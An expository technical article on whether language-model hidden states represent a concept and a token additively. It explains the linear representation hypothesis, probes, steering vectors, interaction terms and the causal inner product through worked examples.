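# Do language models represent a concept and a token as a sum? Additivity and the linear representation hypothesis

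## Hidden states and the idea that concepts are directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a language model represents high-level concepts, such as whether a text is in French or English or whether it is about a man or a woman, as directions in the space of its internal vectors. Much research on the inner workings of language models relies on it. If the hypothesis is true, researchers can find a concept inside a model, or change it, with ordinary linear algebra. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, searched Google Scholar for papers that use the phrase and counted 11 new ones in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. The phrase covers several claims. One of the stronger ones is that the vector for a word in its context is the sum of one part for the word and another for the concept. Understanding that claim requires some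 knowledge of what these vectors are and how a model computes them.

### From text to vectors and back

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA-2, a Meta model common in this literature, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Given the tokens so far, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks one of these tokens, appends it, and runs the model again. Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture for such models.

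A transformer starts by looking up each token in the embedding matrix, a table that holds one learned vector (a list of numbers) per token. Each vector has 768 numbers in a small model and several thousand in a large one. At this stage, the token "walk" has the same vector in every sentence.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two components, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. The attention component takes a weighted mix of the vectors at the current and earlier positions, applies a linear transformation, and brings the result to the current position. Neighbouring words can affect the vector for "walk" only through attention, so whatever marks it as a verb in "they walk to school" has to come from there. The feedforward component works on one position at a time. It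 multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Neither component overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), lightly adapted:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Δ_ℓ(attention) + Δ_ℓ(feedforward)

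The hidden state h_ℓ is the vector that the model holds for one position in the text after layer ℓ. Each layer reads from the running total through a linear projection and adds its output to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues described it this way in 2021 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of web articles on reverse-engineering transformers.

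After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. It first normalises the hidden state, which roughly means rescaling it to a standard length. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which holds one output vector per token. Each token's score, or logit, is the dot product of the normalised hidden state and that token's output vector. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 in a three-token vocabulary give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

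A useful fact follows from that last step. Write h for the final hidden state after normalisation and u for a token's output vector. The softmax's denominator cancels when one probability is divided by another, which leaves

log [ p(queen) / p(king) ] = h · (u_queen − u_king)

At the end of the model, the log-odds between any two words are therefore a linear function of the vector h. Adding a fixed vector v to h changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by v · (u_queen − u_king), which is the same in every context. The architecture guarantees this only at this point in the model.

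The residual stream is a running sum of layer outputs, but that doesn't imply that it stores concepts and words as a sum. John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues against this inference. If someone adds a vector v to the hidden state at a middle layer, every later layer takes a different input, passes it through nonlinear functions, and writes a different output. The final hidden state is therefore not the old one plus v, or even the old one plus some simple function of v. Hewitt also observes that a network with no residual connections is a "sum" of its layers' outputs in the same sense, with a weight of one on the latest layer and zero on all the others.

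### Meaning as a direction

The idea that vectors represent meaning is older than the transformer. Earlier systems learned a single vector for each word from the words that appear near it in text. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found regularities among such vectors in a recurrent network, a predecessor of the transformer. In the most famous example, king − man + woman gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

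A toy example in two dimensions shows why this might happen. The first number stands for royalty and the second for being female, so "man" is (0, 0), "woman" is (0, 1), "king" is (1, 0) and "queen" is (1, 1). Then "king" − "man" + "woman" is (1, 0) − (0, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), which is "queen". The step from male to female is the same arrow whether it starts at "man" or at "king", which is what people mean by calling a concept a direction. Real word vectors have no labelled axes, and the arithmetic holds only approximately. How often it succeeds depends heavily on which word pairs the test includes. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) applies the same kind of arithmetic to hidden states in Llama-2-7b.

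Old word vectors were limited because "walk" the noun and "walk" the verb shared one vector. A transformer's hidden states for a word change with the sentence, so directions can encode far more, and people can disagree far more about what "the model represents this concept linearly" should mean.

### Three readings of the hypothesis

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found at least three meanings of "linear representation" in use and named them subspace, measurement and intervention.

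The subspace reading generalizes the king-and-queen idea to all pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "man" and "woman". Under this hypothesis, the difference between the two vectors points the same way for every pair. Park and colleagues allow the differences to vary in length but not to reverse, since the step from "king" to "queen" should not point in the same direction as the step from "woman" to "man".

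On the measurement reading, a concept is linear if a linear probe can detect it in hidden states. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability, such as the probability that the text is French. Because a probe is so simple, its success suggests that the information was already accessible in the hidden state.

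A probe's failure is harder to interpret, because the information may be linearly readable under a description the researchers haven't tried. Lee and colleagues describe a small GPT-style model, trained only on moves from the board game Othello, that Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023. Probes that tried to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes that distinguished the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's reached 99%. A successful probe can also mislead. Park and colleagues point out that if the French texts in the training set were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could partly be a probe for men.

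The intervention reading concerns whether adding a vector can control a model's output. Researchers replace a hidden state h with h + v and check whether the output changes in the intended respect and in no other. They call this steering, and they call v a steering vector. Park and colleagues tried it on LLaMA-2 with the phrase "Long live the", for which the model's most likely next word was "king". They added a male-to-female vector at increasing strengths. The most likely next word became "Queen" at a strength of 0.1 and lower-case "queen" at 0.2, and by 0.3 "king" had dropped out of the top five. In related tests on similar prompts, the same vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but did not change the odds of "King" over "king", as expected.

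These readings are connected, at least at the output end of the model. Suppose the subspace reading holds for output vectors, so that u_queen − u_king is a positive multiple of a shared female direction g. By the log-odds equation above, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" then equal a positive number times h · g, which is a linear probe. The same g works for every such pair of words, with only the multiplier changing. Park and colleagues confirmed a version of this with languages. They built a French-to-Spanish direction from word pairs alone, and it separated French from Spanish passages of Wikipedia, while the male-to-female direction did not help. They also proved a link to intervention and showed that a suitable way of measuring angles between vectors unifies all three readings.

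However, these proofs all rely on the softmax step, and Park and colleagues say that they do not address the activations of intermediate layers. According to Lee and colleagues, studies of sentiment and toxic language found that both probing and steering work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. The proofs therefore don't cover the layers that some of the most striking experiments concern.

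The hypothesis also varies in scope. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, on which models represent all features as directions, from a weak one, on which they represent some features that way. The strong version already has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is so easy to satisfy that Lee and colleagues doubt whether it should be called a hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as "not one hypothesis but a family". Progress depends on choosing a version that could turn out to be false.

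### Is "walk" as a verb a sum?

*Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a hidden state represents a word and a concept as a sum. For example, "walk" can be a noun ("a long walk") or a verb ("they walk to school"). If the representation is additive, the hidden state of "walk" used as a verb equals a part for "walk", which is the same in both uses, plus a part for "verb", which is the same for all verbs. Otherwise, the hidden state also contains something specific to that combination.

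The same question arises for any latent concept, meaning a property other than the current token, such as grammatical class, the truth of a statement, or the task that a prompt implies. For example, a list of countries, each followed by its capital, implies the task of naming capitals, whichever country comes last. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, write the hidden state in such cases as the sum of an overall mean, a vector for the task and a vector for the current token, and they call this a form of the linear representation hypothesis. Additivity is the claim that, apart from variation between contexts, these parts add up to nearly the whole hidden state.

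The transformer architecture allows a token and a concept to combine either additively or non-additively. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 when the token is "walk" and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 when the word is a verb and 0 otherwise. This representation is additive. Now suppose a feedforward layer adds the two numbers, subtracts 1, and applies a standard nonlinear function that replaces negative values with zero. The output is 1 for "walk" as a verb and 0 in the other three cases. If the layer then writes a vector to the residual stream in proportion to that output, the vector appears only for "walk" as a verb, and no sum of a fixed "walk" part and a fixed "verb" part can produce that pattern. Transformers have thousands of such units in every layer, but how much they use them this way for a given set of words and concepts has to be measured.

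An accurate probe does not settle the question either. A probe could identify verbs perfectly even if each verb's hidden state also contained a lot that was specific to that verb, as long as the part shared by all verbs was large enough for the probe to detect.

If a language model represents a concept and a token as a sum, researchers can compute a vector for "verb" from some words and use it on all the others. Otherwise, the vector is only an average over the words used to compute it, and may give wrong results when researchers use it to read or steer the model on other words.

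## What an additive decomposition claims

To test whether hidden states are sums, researchers first choose a set of concepts, such as noun and verb, and a set of tokens, such as "walk", "play" and "run". They collect many hidden states from one layer of a model for every combination and average them. The average for one combination is its cell mean, because the combinations fill the cells of a table with one row per concept and one column per token. A hidden state h with concept k and token a then equals

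h = μ + θ_k + ν_a + γ_ka + ε

### The five terms

The grand mean μ is the average of all the cell means. The concept component θ_k is the average for concept k over all tokens, minus μ. The token component ν_a is the average for token a over all concepts, minus μ. The interaction term γ_ka is what remains of the cell mean after subtracting μ, θ_k and ν_a, such as something specific to "walk" as a verb. The context remainder ε is a single hidden state minus its cell mean. "Walk" is a verb in both "they walk to school" and "we walk home", so those two hidden states differ only in ε.

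The equation holds for any hidden states, because γ_ka and ε absorb everything that the other terms leave out. Additivity is the further claim that γ_ka is zero or negligible for every concept and token in the table. It puts no limit on ε. Yan and colleagues, from whom most of this notation comes, also require ε to shrink towards zero as the context gets longer, so that concept and token together determine the hidden state. A model could meet either condition without the other, and which conditions it meets could differ between layers.

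The terms are not yet unique. Adding (5, 5) to every concept component and subtracting it from every token component leaves every sum as it was. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, point out that a vector with this much freedom has no meaning of its own. Their remedy is to make the components of each factor sum to zero, where a factor is one of the properties that label the table. With an interaction term, the full set of conditions is

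Σ_k θ_k = 0 and Σ_a ν_a = 0

Σ_k γ_ka = 0 for every token a, and Σ_a γ_ka = 0 for every concept k

and ε averages to zero within each cell. The averages defined above meet all these conditions, and no other choice does.

As a result, the components are relative, so θ_verb describes verbs in comparison with the other concepts in the table. If the only other concept is "noun", then θ_noun = −θ_verb, and θ_verb is half the average difference between the verb and noun cells.

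Trager and colleagues also proved that these averages give the additive vectors closest to the cell means, as measured by total squared distance. A large interaction term therefore can't be the result of a poor choice of θ and ν, because no other choice would make that distance smaller.

### Equal shifts and parallelograms

Hold the token fixed at a and change the concept from j to k. The grand mean and the token component cancel, so the concept shift between the two cell means is

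(θ_k − θ_j) + (γ_ka − γ_ja)

If the interaction term is zero, the shift is θ_k − θ_j, which is the same for every token a.

The converse also holds, so additivity is equivalent to equal concept shifts. Suppose the shift between any two concepts is the same for every token. Then γ_ka − γ_ja does not depend on a. Both terms average to zero over the tokens, so their difference is zero, and γ_ka is the same for every concept. Since γ_ka also averages to zero over the concepts, it is zero.

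For two concepts and two tokens, equal shifts mean that the four cell means are the corners of a parallelogram (or lie on a line, if the parallelogram is flat). The king-and-queen arithmetic is a case of this. Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, worked out the interaction term for "woman" when the factors are sex and royalty. It is

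¼ (woman − man − queen + king)

This is zero exactly when "woman" − "man" equals "queen" − "king", so the two shifts must match in length as well as direction.

A numerical example shows how the condition can fail. Concepts A and B and tokens x and y have these cell means in two dimensions:

| Cell | Cell mean | μ + θ_k + ν_a | γ_ka |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, x | (3.5, 4.5) | (3, 4) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| A, y | (2.5, −0.5) | (3, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
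| B, x | (0.5, 3.5) | (1, 4) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| B, y | (1.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The average of the four cell means is μ = (2, 2). The two cells with concept A average (3, 2), so θ_A = (3, 2) − (2, 2) = (1, 0). The two cells with token x average (2, 4), so ν_x = (0, 2). These three vectors add up to (3, 4), but the cell mean for A with x is (3.5, 4.5), which leaves γ_Ax = (0.5, 0.5).

Going from B to A therefore moves the cell mean by (3, 1) when the token is x and by (1, −1) when it is y. The average shift, θ_A − θ_B = (2, 0), is wrong for both tokens. Predicting the cell A, x from the other three by the king-and-queen method gives (2.5, −0.5) + (0.5, 3.5) − (1.5, 0.5) = (1.5, 2.5). This differs from the true value by (2, 2), four times the interaction term.

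### What additivity implies for predictions

Log-odds are linear in the model's normalised final hidden state. If that state is additive, the average log-odds in each cell are also the sum of one part that depends on the concept and another that depends on the current token. Changing the concept then changes the average log-odds by the same amount for every current token.

Some tasks fit an additive decomposition easily. Suppose a prompt implies either "name the capital" or "name the language", and the current token is "France" or "Japan". "Paris" can get part of its score from the capital task and part from "France", and "French" can get part from the language task and part from "France". The right answer then gets the highest score in all four cases.

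Other tasks can't satisfy additivity. Suppose the vocabulary contains x and y, and the prompt implies either "repeat the current token" or "give the other one". Changing the task from "give the other one" to "repeat" must raise the odds of x over y when the current token is x, and lower them when it is y. No sum of a task part and a token part can do both, so a model that performs both tasks correctly must have an interaction term in its final hidden states.

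Trager and colleagues proved the general version in 2024. As long as the output vectors differ in enough directions, the final vectors are additive if and only if the two factors affect the odds independently in this way. They note that the result covers only the vectors just before the softmax. A middle layer could still represent "repeat" and x as a sum, with later layers combining them.

### Can any representation count as a sum?

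One objection is that the claim of additivity is empty, because any set of vectors can be written as a sum if the concepts can be chosen freely. In the four-cell example, we could treat "A with x" and each of the other three combinations as a separate concept. Each cell would then have its own concept component, the token components would be unnecessary, and the interaction term would disappear.

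A subtler version keeps A, B, x and y and adds a third feature, "match", which is +1 for A with x and for B with y, and −1 for the other two cells. Every cell mean is now exactly

(2, 2) ± (1, 0) ± (0, 2) ± (0.5, 0.5)

with the signs set by the concept, the token and the match. This looks like a textbook case of features as directions. But the vectors are the same as before, and the interaction term has merely acquired a name. Some feature dictionaries do list combinations in this way.

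The objection is correct about sums in general. Trager and colleagues showed in 2024 that if interaction terms are allowed, any assignment of vectors to combinations has exactly one decomposition of this kind, so the existence of a decomposition is not evidence of anything. To make a refutable claim, one has to name the factors beforehand and assert that the terms for single factors are enough without interaction terms.

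To test whether a concept and a token add, researchers must define the factors by something other than the hidden states under test. Each concept must also occur with several tokens, because otherwise there is only one shift and nothing to compare it with. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) include both requirements in their definition in *Do vision models know that three is three?*. They start with a fixed list of factors and their possible values, and they call a model additively linear if changing one factor from a given value to another moves the vector by the same amount whatever the values of the other factors. The studies of language models do something similar. Yan and colleagues choose the task before they generate the sequence, and Houghton and colleagues use standard grammatical classes from linguistics.

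Once the factors are fixed, additivity strongly constrains the cell means. A table with K concepts and V tokens has K × V of them. The concept components sum to zero, and so do the token components, so together with the grand mean they contain only K + V − 1 vectors that can vary freely. The other (K − 1)(V − 1) belong to the interaction term, which is zero if the table is additive. Houghton and colleagues built an artificial language with 60 words and 4 classes, which gives 240 cell means. If these are additive, 63 vectors determine all of them, and the 177 free vectors in the interaction term are zero. In a two-by-two table only one vector must be zero, so a single parallelogram is much weaker evidence of additivity than a large additive table.

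Whether a set of vectors is additive depends on how the vectors are labelled. In the third column of the table above, the additive values are (3, 4) for A with x, (3, 0) for A with y, (1, 4) for B with x and (1, 0) for B with y. The shift from B to A is (2, 0) for both tokens. If we exchange the labels x and y for B only, the shift becomes (2, 4) for x and (2, −4) for y, so the same four vectors are no longer additive.

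### The components depend on the table

Researchers also have to decide which concepts and tokens to include. If the interaction term is exactly zero, this choice matters little. Adding a token doesn't change any θ_k, and adding a concept shifts every θ_k by the same vector, so the difference θ_A − θ_B stays the same.

With an interaction term, θ_A − θ_B is an average of unequal shifts, so it depends on which tokens are included and how much each counts. In the example, it is (2, 0) when x and y count equally and (2.5, 0.5) when x counts three times as much as y. Neither value is the true "A" direction, because no single direction describes the shift for both tokens.

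Trager and colleagues gave an example of this in 2023, using phrases that combine a colour with an object, such as "green house", which can also suggest a greenhouse. They computed a component for "green" by averaging over four objects, added it to the component for "house" and the grand mean, and passed the result to the image generator Stable Diffusion. In this sum "green" meant the colour, as it does with most objects. When they instead computed the "green" component from "house" alone, strengthening it made the pictures look more like greenhouses.

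Uneven data can cause a different error, even when the cell means are perfectly additive. If, in the rectangle with its original labels, A occurs with x in nine cases out of ten and B occurs with x in one out of ten, the average over all cases is (3, 3.6) for A and (1, 0.4) for B. The difference is (2, 3.2), although the concept shift is (2, 0) for both tokens. The extra 3.2 comes from the tokens. Averaging the cell means, with each cell counted once, avoids this error.

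The result can also depend on which inputs the table covers. Sonthalia and colleagues tested whether the step from "two" to "three" has a consistent direction in 46 vision models, using pictures of dots, fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. They detected a consistent direction within each kind of picture in every model, but detected one shared between different kinds in only 47% of cases. Their pairs of pictures were only approximately matched, and failing to detect a shared direction doesn't prove that there is none. Still, equal shifts would require a shared direction, so a model might look additive on a table of finger pictures but not on one that also included digits.

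### The same arithmetic with other factors

The decomposition can also be applied to factors other than a concept and a token. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2023) applied it to a token's position in a text and the text itself. They wrote each hidden state as the sum of a grand mean, a component for the position, a component for the text and a residual. They compared this to two-way analysis of variance, a standard statistical method for dividing variation between two factors.

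In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the position components trace a smooth curve, often a spiral, and the text components form clusters by topic. The position components stay fairly stable when the table changes. In BLOOM, an open multilingual model, their estimated dimension was about ten for both ordinary web text and sequences of random tokens. Their size varies a lot between models. One measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, compares the largest direction of the position components with the largest direction of the overall variation. On the same web text, it averaged 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.14 in Llama 2.

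These findings are about the components and don't establish whether position and topic combine additively. Each text has only one token at each position, so each cell holds a single hidden state. We therefore can't tell how much of the residual is a true interaction between position and topic, and how much comes from other things that change along the text, especially the current token. Song and Zhong call the residual "not negligible" and say that it contains information about specific tokens.

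Trager and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by using short captions that each paired an attribute with an object. They studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns captions and images into vectors and gives matching pairs a high dot product. Every caption followed the template "an image of a [attribute] [object]", so only the attribute and object varied, and any part of a caption's vector that an additive approximation missed had to come from the combination of the two.

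They then tested whether the approximation was good enough to classify images. One dataset had 115 attributes and 245 objects, which make 28,175 possible captions. Comparing each image with all the captions identified the right pair 7.7% of the time. Using 360 vectors instead, one per attribute and one per object, raised this to 11.5%. On a smaller dataset of shoes, the same change lowered accuracy from 12.4% to 10.8%.

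This is weaker evidence for additivity than it seems. They also proved that the additive vectors lead to the same caption as the originals whenever the best object for an image is the same for every attribute and the best attribute is the same for every object. Both conditions can hold even when the interaction term is large, as long as it never changes which caption scores highest.

A direct measurement shows a weaker fit. On the larger dataset, the paper reports an average squared distance of 0.23 between a caption's vector and its additive approximation, and 0.78 between the vectors of two captions. If both figures are squared distances, as the paper describes them, the second is roughly twice the variance, and the interaction makes up more than half of the variation between captions. Idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple" also fitted a sum less well than similar phrases with ordinary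 meanings.

Additivity can also arise without any learning. An untrained version of CLIP's text encoder had a leftover of only 0.04, which Trager and colleagues took as a sign that its vectors were already close to additive. But the untrained encoder also placed the captions close together, with an average squared distance of 0.10, so its leftover was larger relative to the spread of the captions than it was after training.

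Their 2024 experiment supports the point better because it tracked the relative size of the interaction term. They trained a small transformer to predict a third number from two others, each between 1 and 10. In one version, each input token affected the odds independently, and the final vectors were roughly additive before training and stayed so. In a second version, they shuffled the pairs so that the independent factors no longer corresponded to single tokens. The vectors were not additive in those factors at first but became so during training. In a third version, the data had no independent factors. The vectors began roughly additive in the two tokens and lost that additivity during training.

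## How additivity differs from linear readability, shared direction and orthogonality

Researchers usually cite one of three findings as evidence that a model represents a concept linearly: a linear probe can read the concept from the model's representations, changing the concept shifts those representations in similar directions, or the concept's direction is at right angles to those of other concepts. None of these findings establishes additivity, and small numerical examples show why.

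### Reading a concept with a probe

A concept is linearly readable if there are weights w and a threshold such that w · h is above the threshold for every hidden state h with concept A and below it for every hidden state with concept B. Lee and colleagues call this linear separability and treat it as a fourth meaning of "linear representation". Linear readability needs its own definition because a standard probe learns its weights and threshold from labelled examples, whereas Park and colleagues' theorem on probes fixes the weights in advance as the concept's direction.

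In the four-cell example from the previous section, the first number of the cell mean is 3.5 or 2.5 with A and 0.5 or 1.5 with B. A probe that reads only this number, with a threshold of 2, makes no mistakes. But the concept shift differs between the tokens, at (3, 1) for token x and (1, −1) for token y. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Here it is 2/√20, or about 0.45, so the shifts are about 63 degrees apart.

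The decomposition explains how this is possible. A probe's score for a cell mean is

w · μ + w · θ_k + w · ν_a + w · γ_ka

so the probe is blind to any part of the interaction term that is perpendicular to w. Along w, it tolerates any interaction that doesn't push a cell across the threshold. Suppose each cell mean had a third number, equal to 100 for A with x and B with y, and −100 for the other two cells. The interaction would dwarf everything else in the table, and the probe on the first number would still be perfect.

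Additivity doesn't guarantee readability either. Suppose the hidden state is a single number. Concept A adds 1 and B subtracts 1, while the tokens x, y and z add −2, 0 and 2. The cell means are −1, 1 and 3 for A, and −3, −1 and 1 for B. These means are additive, but A with x and B with y are both −1, so no probe can tell them apart. This can only happen if the difference between two token components cancels the concept shift. With thousands of dimensions and a modest number of tokens, there is often a direction along which the concept varies and the token components don't, and a probe can read the concept along that direction.

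Probe scores that are equal across tokens would be better evidence for additivity than scores that are only correct. If the average score depends on the concept but not on the token, the interaction has no component along w. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, proved a version of this for a set of probes, one for each value of each factor. If every probe gives one fixed score when its value is present and another when it is absent, the vectors must be additive, except for any part that is perpendicular to all the probes' weights. This condition is demanding. For two factors with 20 values each, it requires at least 39 dimensions, whereas two dimensions are enough for probes that only have to pick the right value.

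### The same direction with different lengths

Sonthalia and colleagues distinguish a shared direction from additivity by a scaling factor, α. A shared direction requires every concept shift to equal αv, where v is fixed and the number α can vary from case to case. Additivity requires every shift to equal v itself. Additivity therefore implies a shared direction, but a concept can have a shared direction without being additive.

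For example, take these cell means:

| | Token x | Token y |
|---|---|---|
| Concept B | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Concept A | (1, 0) | (3, 2) |

The shift from B to A is (1, 0) for x and (3, 0) for y. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it is 1 for these two shifts, even though the four points form a trapezium instead of a parallelogram and the interaction term for A with x is (−0.5, 0). Steering with the average shift, (2, 0), moves both tokens in the right direction, but moves x too far and y not far enough.

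The evidence from Park and colleagues for shared directions has the same limit. They tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2's output vectors, using pairs of words such as "accept" and "accepts". For each pair, they estimated the concept's direction from all the other pairs and measured how far the difference between the pair's two vectors extended along it. These differences extended clearly further than differences between random words for every concept except thing to part, such as "bus" and "seats". This is good evidence that a concept's differences tend to point the same way, but it doesn't test whether they are equal.

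The gap is much wider if α can be negative, as Sonthalia and colleagues' wording allows. In the earlier example, the model must either repeat the current token or give the other one, so changing the task has opposite effects for x and y. If the two shifts are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), they lie on one line, but their average is zero and the task's entire effect is interaction. Park and colleagues' definition excludes this case because it doesn't let differences reverse. Sonthalia and colleagues would also notice it in practice, because they measure cosine similarity, which is −1 here.

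### Right angles

Two vectors are orthogonal if their dot product is zero. Concept and token components can add up exactly without being orthogonal. Take a grand mean of zero, concept components of ±(1, 0) and token components of ±(1, 1), with the plus signs for A and x:

| | Token x | Token y |
|---|---|---|
| Concept A | (2, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Concept B | (0, 1) | (−2, −1) |

The shift from B to A is (2, 0) for both tokens, so there is no interaction, even though the two components are only 45 degrees apart. The shift changes only the first number, but because the components overlap, that number can't always distinguish A from B. It is 0 for both A with y and B with x. The first number minus the second does distinguish them, since it is 1 for both cells with A and −1 for both cells with B. The best direction for reading a concept can therefore differ from the direction in which the concept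 moves the hidden state.

Concept and token components can also be orthogonal when the interaction is large. Let the concept components be ±(1, 0, 0), with plus for A, and the token components ±(0, 1, 0). Let the interaction term be (0, 0, 1) for A with x and B with y, and (0, 0, −1) for the other two combinations. The shift from B to A is then (2, 0, 2) for x and (2, 0, −2) for y. These shifts are orthogonal, so they don't share a direction. The four cell means are all equally far apart, as they would also be if each combination had its own unrelated vector.

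Orthogonality also affects whether a probe works on combinations missing from its training data. Suppose we train a probe on three cells of the overlapping example (A with x, A with y and B with y), choosing the boundary with the widest margin between the two concepts. That boundary lies where the first number is −1. The remaining cell, B with x, has a first number of 0, so the probe wrongly assigns it to A. The representation is additive and a perfect probe exists, but training on these three cells doesn't find it.

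Uselis and colleagues proved a theorem about this kind of failure. They consider linear probes trained by gradient descent on any three of the four combinations of two yes-or-no factors. The probes classify the fourth combination correctly, and give the same probabilities whichever three they were trained on, if and only if the vectors are additive and the shifts for the two factors are orthogonal. The theorem extends to more factors, but it assumes a fixed encoder and exact agreement between differently trained probes, and real systems meet these assumptions only approximately.

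Their measurements show that concept directions can be close to orthogonal even when an encoder's vectors are far from a sum. They studied image encoders from several families, including CLIP, on datasets that vary properties such as shape, size and colour. The average cosine similarity between directions for different concepts was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. But a sum of one vector per concept accounted for only 40–60% of the variation, even after they discarded the directions that their probes did not use. A random baseline accounted for 12–42%.

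### Changes of coordinates and the causal inner product

Angles have a further problem, which is that they depend on the choice of axes. Multiplying every hidden state by an invertible matrix T amounts to describing the same space with different axes. The decomposition becomes

Th = Tμ + Tθ_k + Tν_a + Tγ_ka + Tε

The new components still satisfy the sum-to-zero constraints, so they are the correct ones for the new coordinates. An invertible matrix sends only the zero vector to zero, so Tγ_ka is zero exactly when γ_ka is. Geometrically, T maps parallelograms to parallelograms. It also preserves shared directions, and it preserves readability because a probe's weights can change to compensate.

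An invertible change of coordinates can change angles. In the overlapping example, the matrix that turns (p, q) into (p − q, q) leaves the concept component at (1, 0) but moves the token component from (1, 1) to (0, 1), which makes the two orthogonal. A change of coordinates can also change the relative size of an interaction. In the three-dimensional example, the interaction made up a third of the squared variation between the cells, and dividing the third coordinate by ten reduces this to 0.5%. The choice of coordinates can therefore affect whether an interaction is negligible, though not whether it is exactly zero.

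Park and colleagues showed that a language model's output probabilities don't determine the coordinates of its final hidden states and output vectors. If we replace every output vector u by Au + b, for any invertible matrix A and fixed vector b, and every final hidden state h by (A⁻¹)ᵀh, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, then all the logits in a given context change by the same amount. The softmax cancels this change, so the probabilities stay the same. The training objective depends only on those probabilities, so it is also the same in either set of coordinates. There is therefore no obvious reason for the ordinary angle between two concept directions to mean anything.

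They fix this by choosing a measure of angle that reflects what the concepts mean. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and sex are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not, because a word can't undergo both. A causal inner product replaces the dot product with v · Mw, where the matrix M makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts orthogonal.

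To find M without listing every concept, Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are unrelated across the vocabulary. For example, if you draw a word at random and learn that it is French, you learn almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this assumption, the inverse of the output vectors' covariance matrix can serve as M. A covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and how much each pair varies together. Other choices of M would also satisfy their conditions, and they say they have no principle for preferring this one.

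Suppose the four vectors from the overlapping example are the output vectors for "king" (−2, −1), "queen" (0, −1), "roi" (0, 1) and "reine" (2, 1), and that these words are the whole vocabulary. The step from male to female is (2, 0) and the step from English to French is (2, 2), so their dot product is 4. The covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse M has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying (2, 2) by M gives (0, 2), whose dot product with (2, 0) is zero, so the two concepts are orthogonal under the new inner product.

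The same matrix also gives a better steering vector. Adding (2, 0) to the final hidden state raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 4, but it also raises those of "roi" over "king" by 4, pushing the output towards French. Multiplying (2, 0) by M gives (2, −2), which also raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 4 but does not change those of "roi" over "king". The causal inner product thus connects directions among output vectors, which serve as probes, to the vectors to add when steering the model.

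Park and colleagues then checked the angles between the directions for their 27 concepts in LLaMA-2. Most pairs were close to orthogonal under the causal inner product, and the exceptions were mainly related concepts, such as verb forms or language pairs. To their surprise, the ordinary dot product also worked fairly well in that model. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, only the causal inner product worked well.

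Lee and colleagues report two objections to this evidence. Golechha and Nandi pointed out in 2024 that random directions are also nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces. In LLaMA-2, which has 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value. Golechha and colleagues then showed that whitening, the rescaling that the inverse covariance matrix performs, can make random vectors nearly orthogonal even when the concepts are not separable. Neither objection explains why related concepts overlap, but some of the overlap is built in, because English-to-French and French-to-German pairs both involve French words. In any case, near-orthogonality doesn't determine whether a representation is additive, and no choice of inner product can remove an interaction term.

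### Exclusive-or

Additivity prevents a linear probe from reading the exclusive-or of two properties, which is whether exactly one of them holds. Let the concept k be 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false, and let a be 1 for one token and 0 for another. A probe for exclusive-or must give a positive score when k and a differ and a negative score when they are the same.

If the cell means are additive, any linear function of them has the form u(k) + v(a), where u(k) collects the grand mean, the threshold and the concept component, and v(a) comes from the token component. The probe would need

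u(0) + v(1) > 0 and u(1) + v(0) > 0

u(0) + v(0) < 0 and u(1) + v(1) < 0

Adding the first two inequalities gives u(0) + u(1) + v(0) + v(1) > 0, and adding the last two gives u(0) + u(1) + v(0) + v(1) < 0. These can't both be true, so no such probe exists. Geometrically, the two diagonals of a parallelogram cross at their midpoints, so no flat boundary can have one diagonal on each side. A probe can get at most three of the four cells right.

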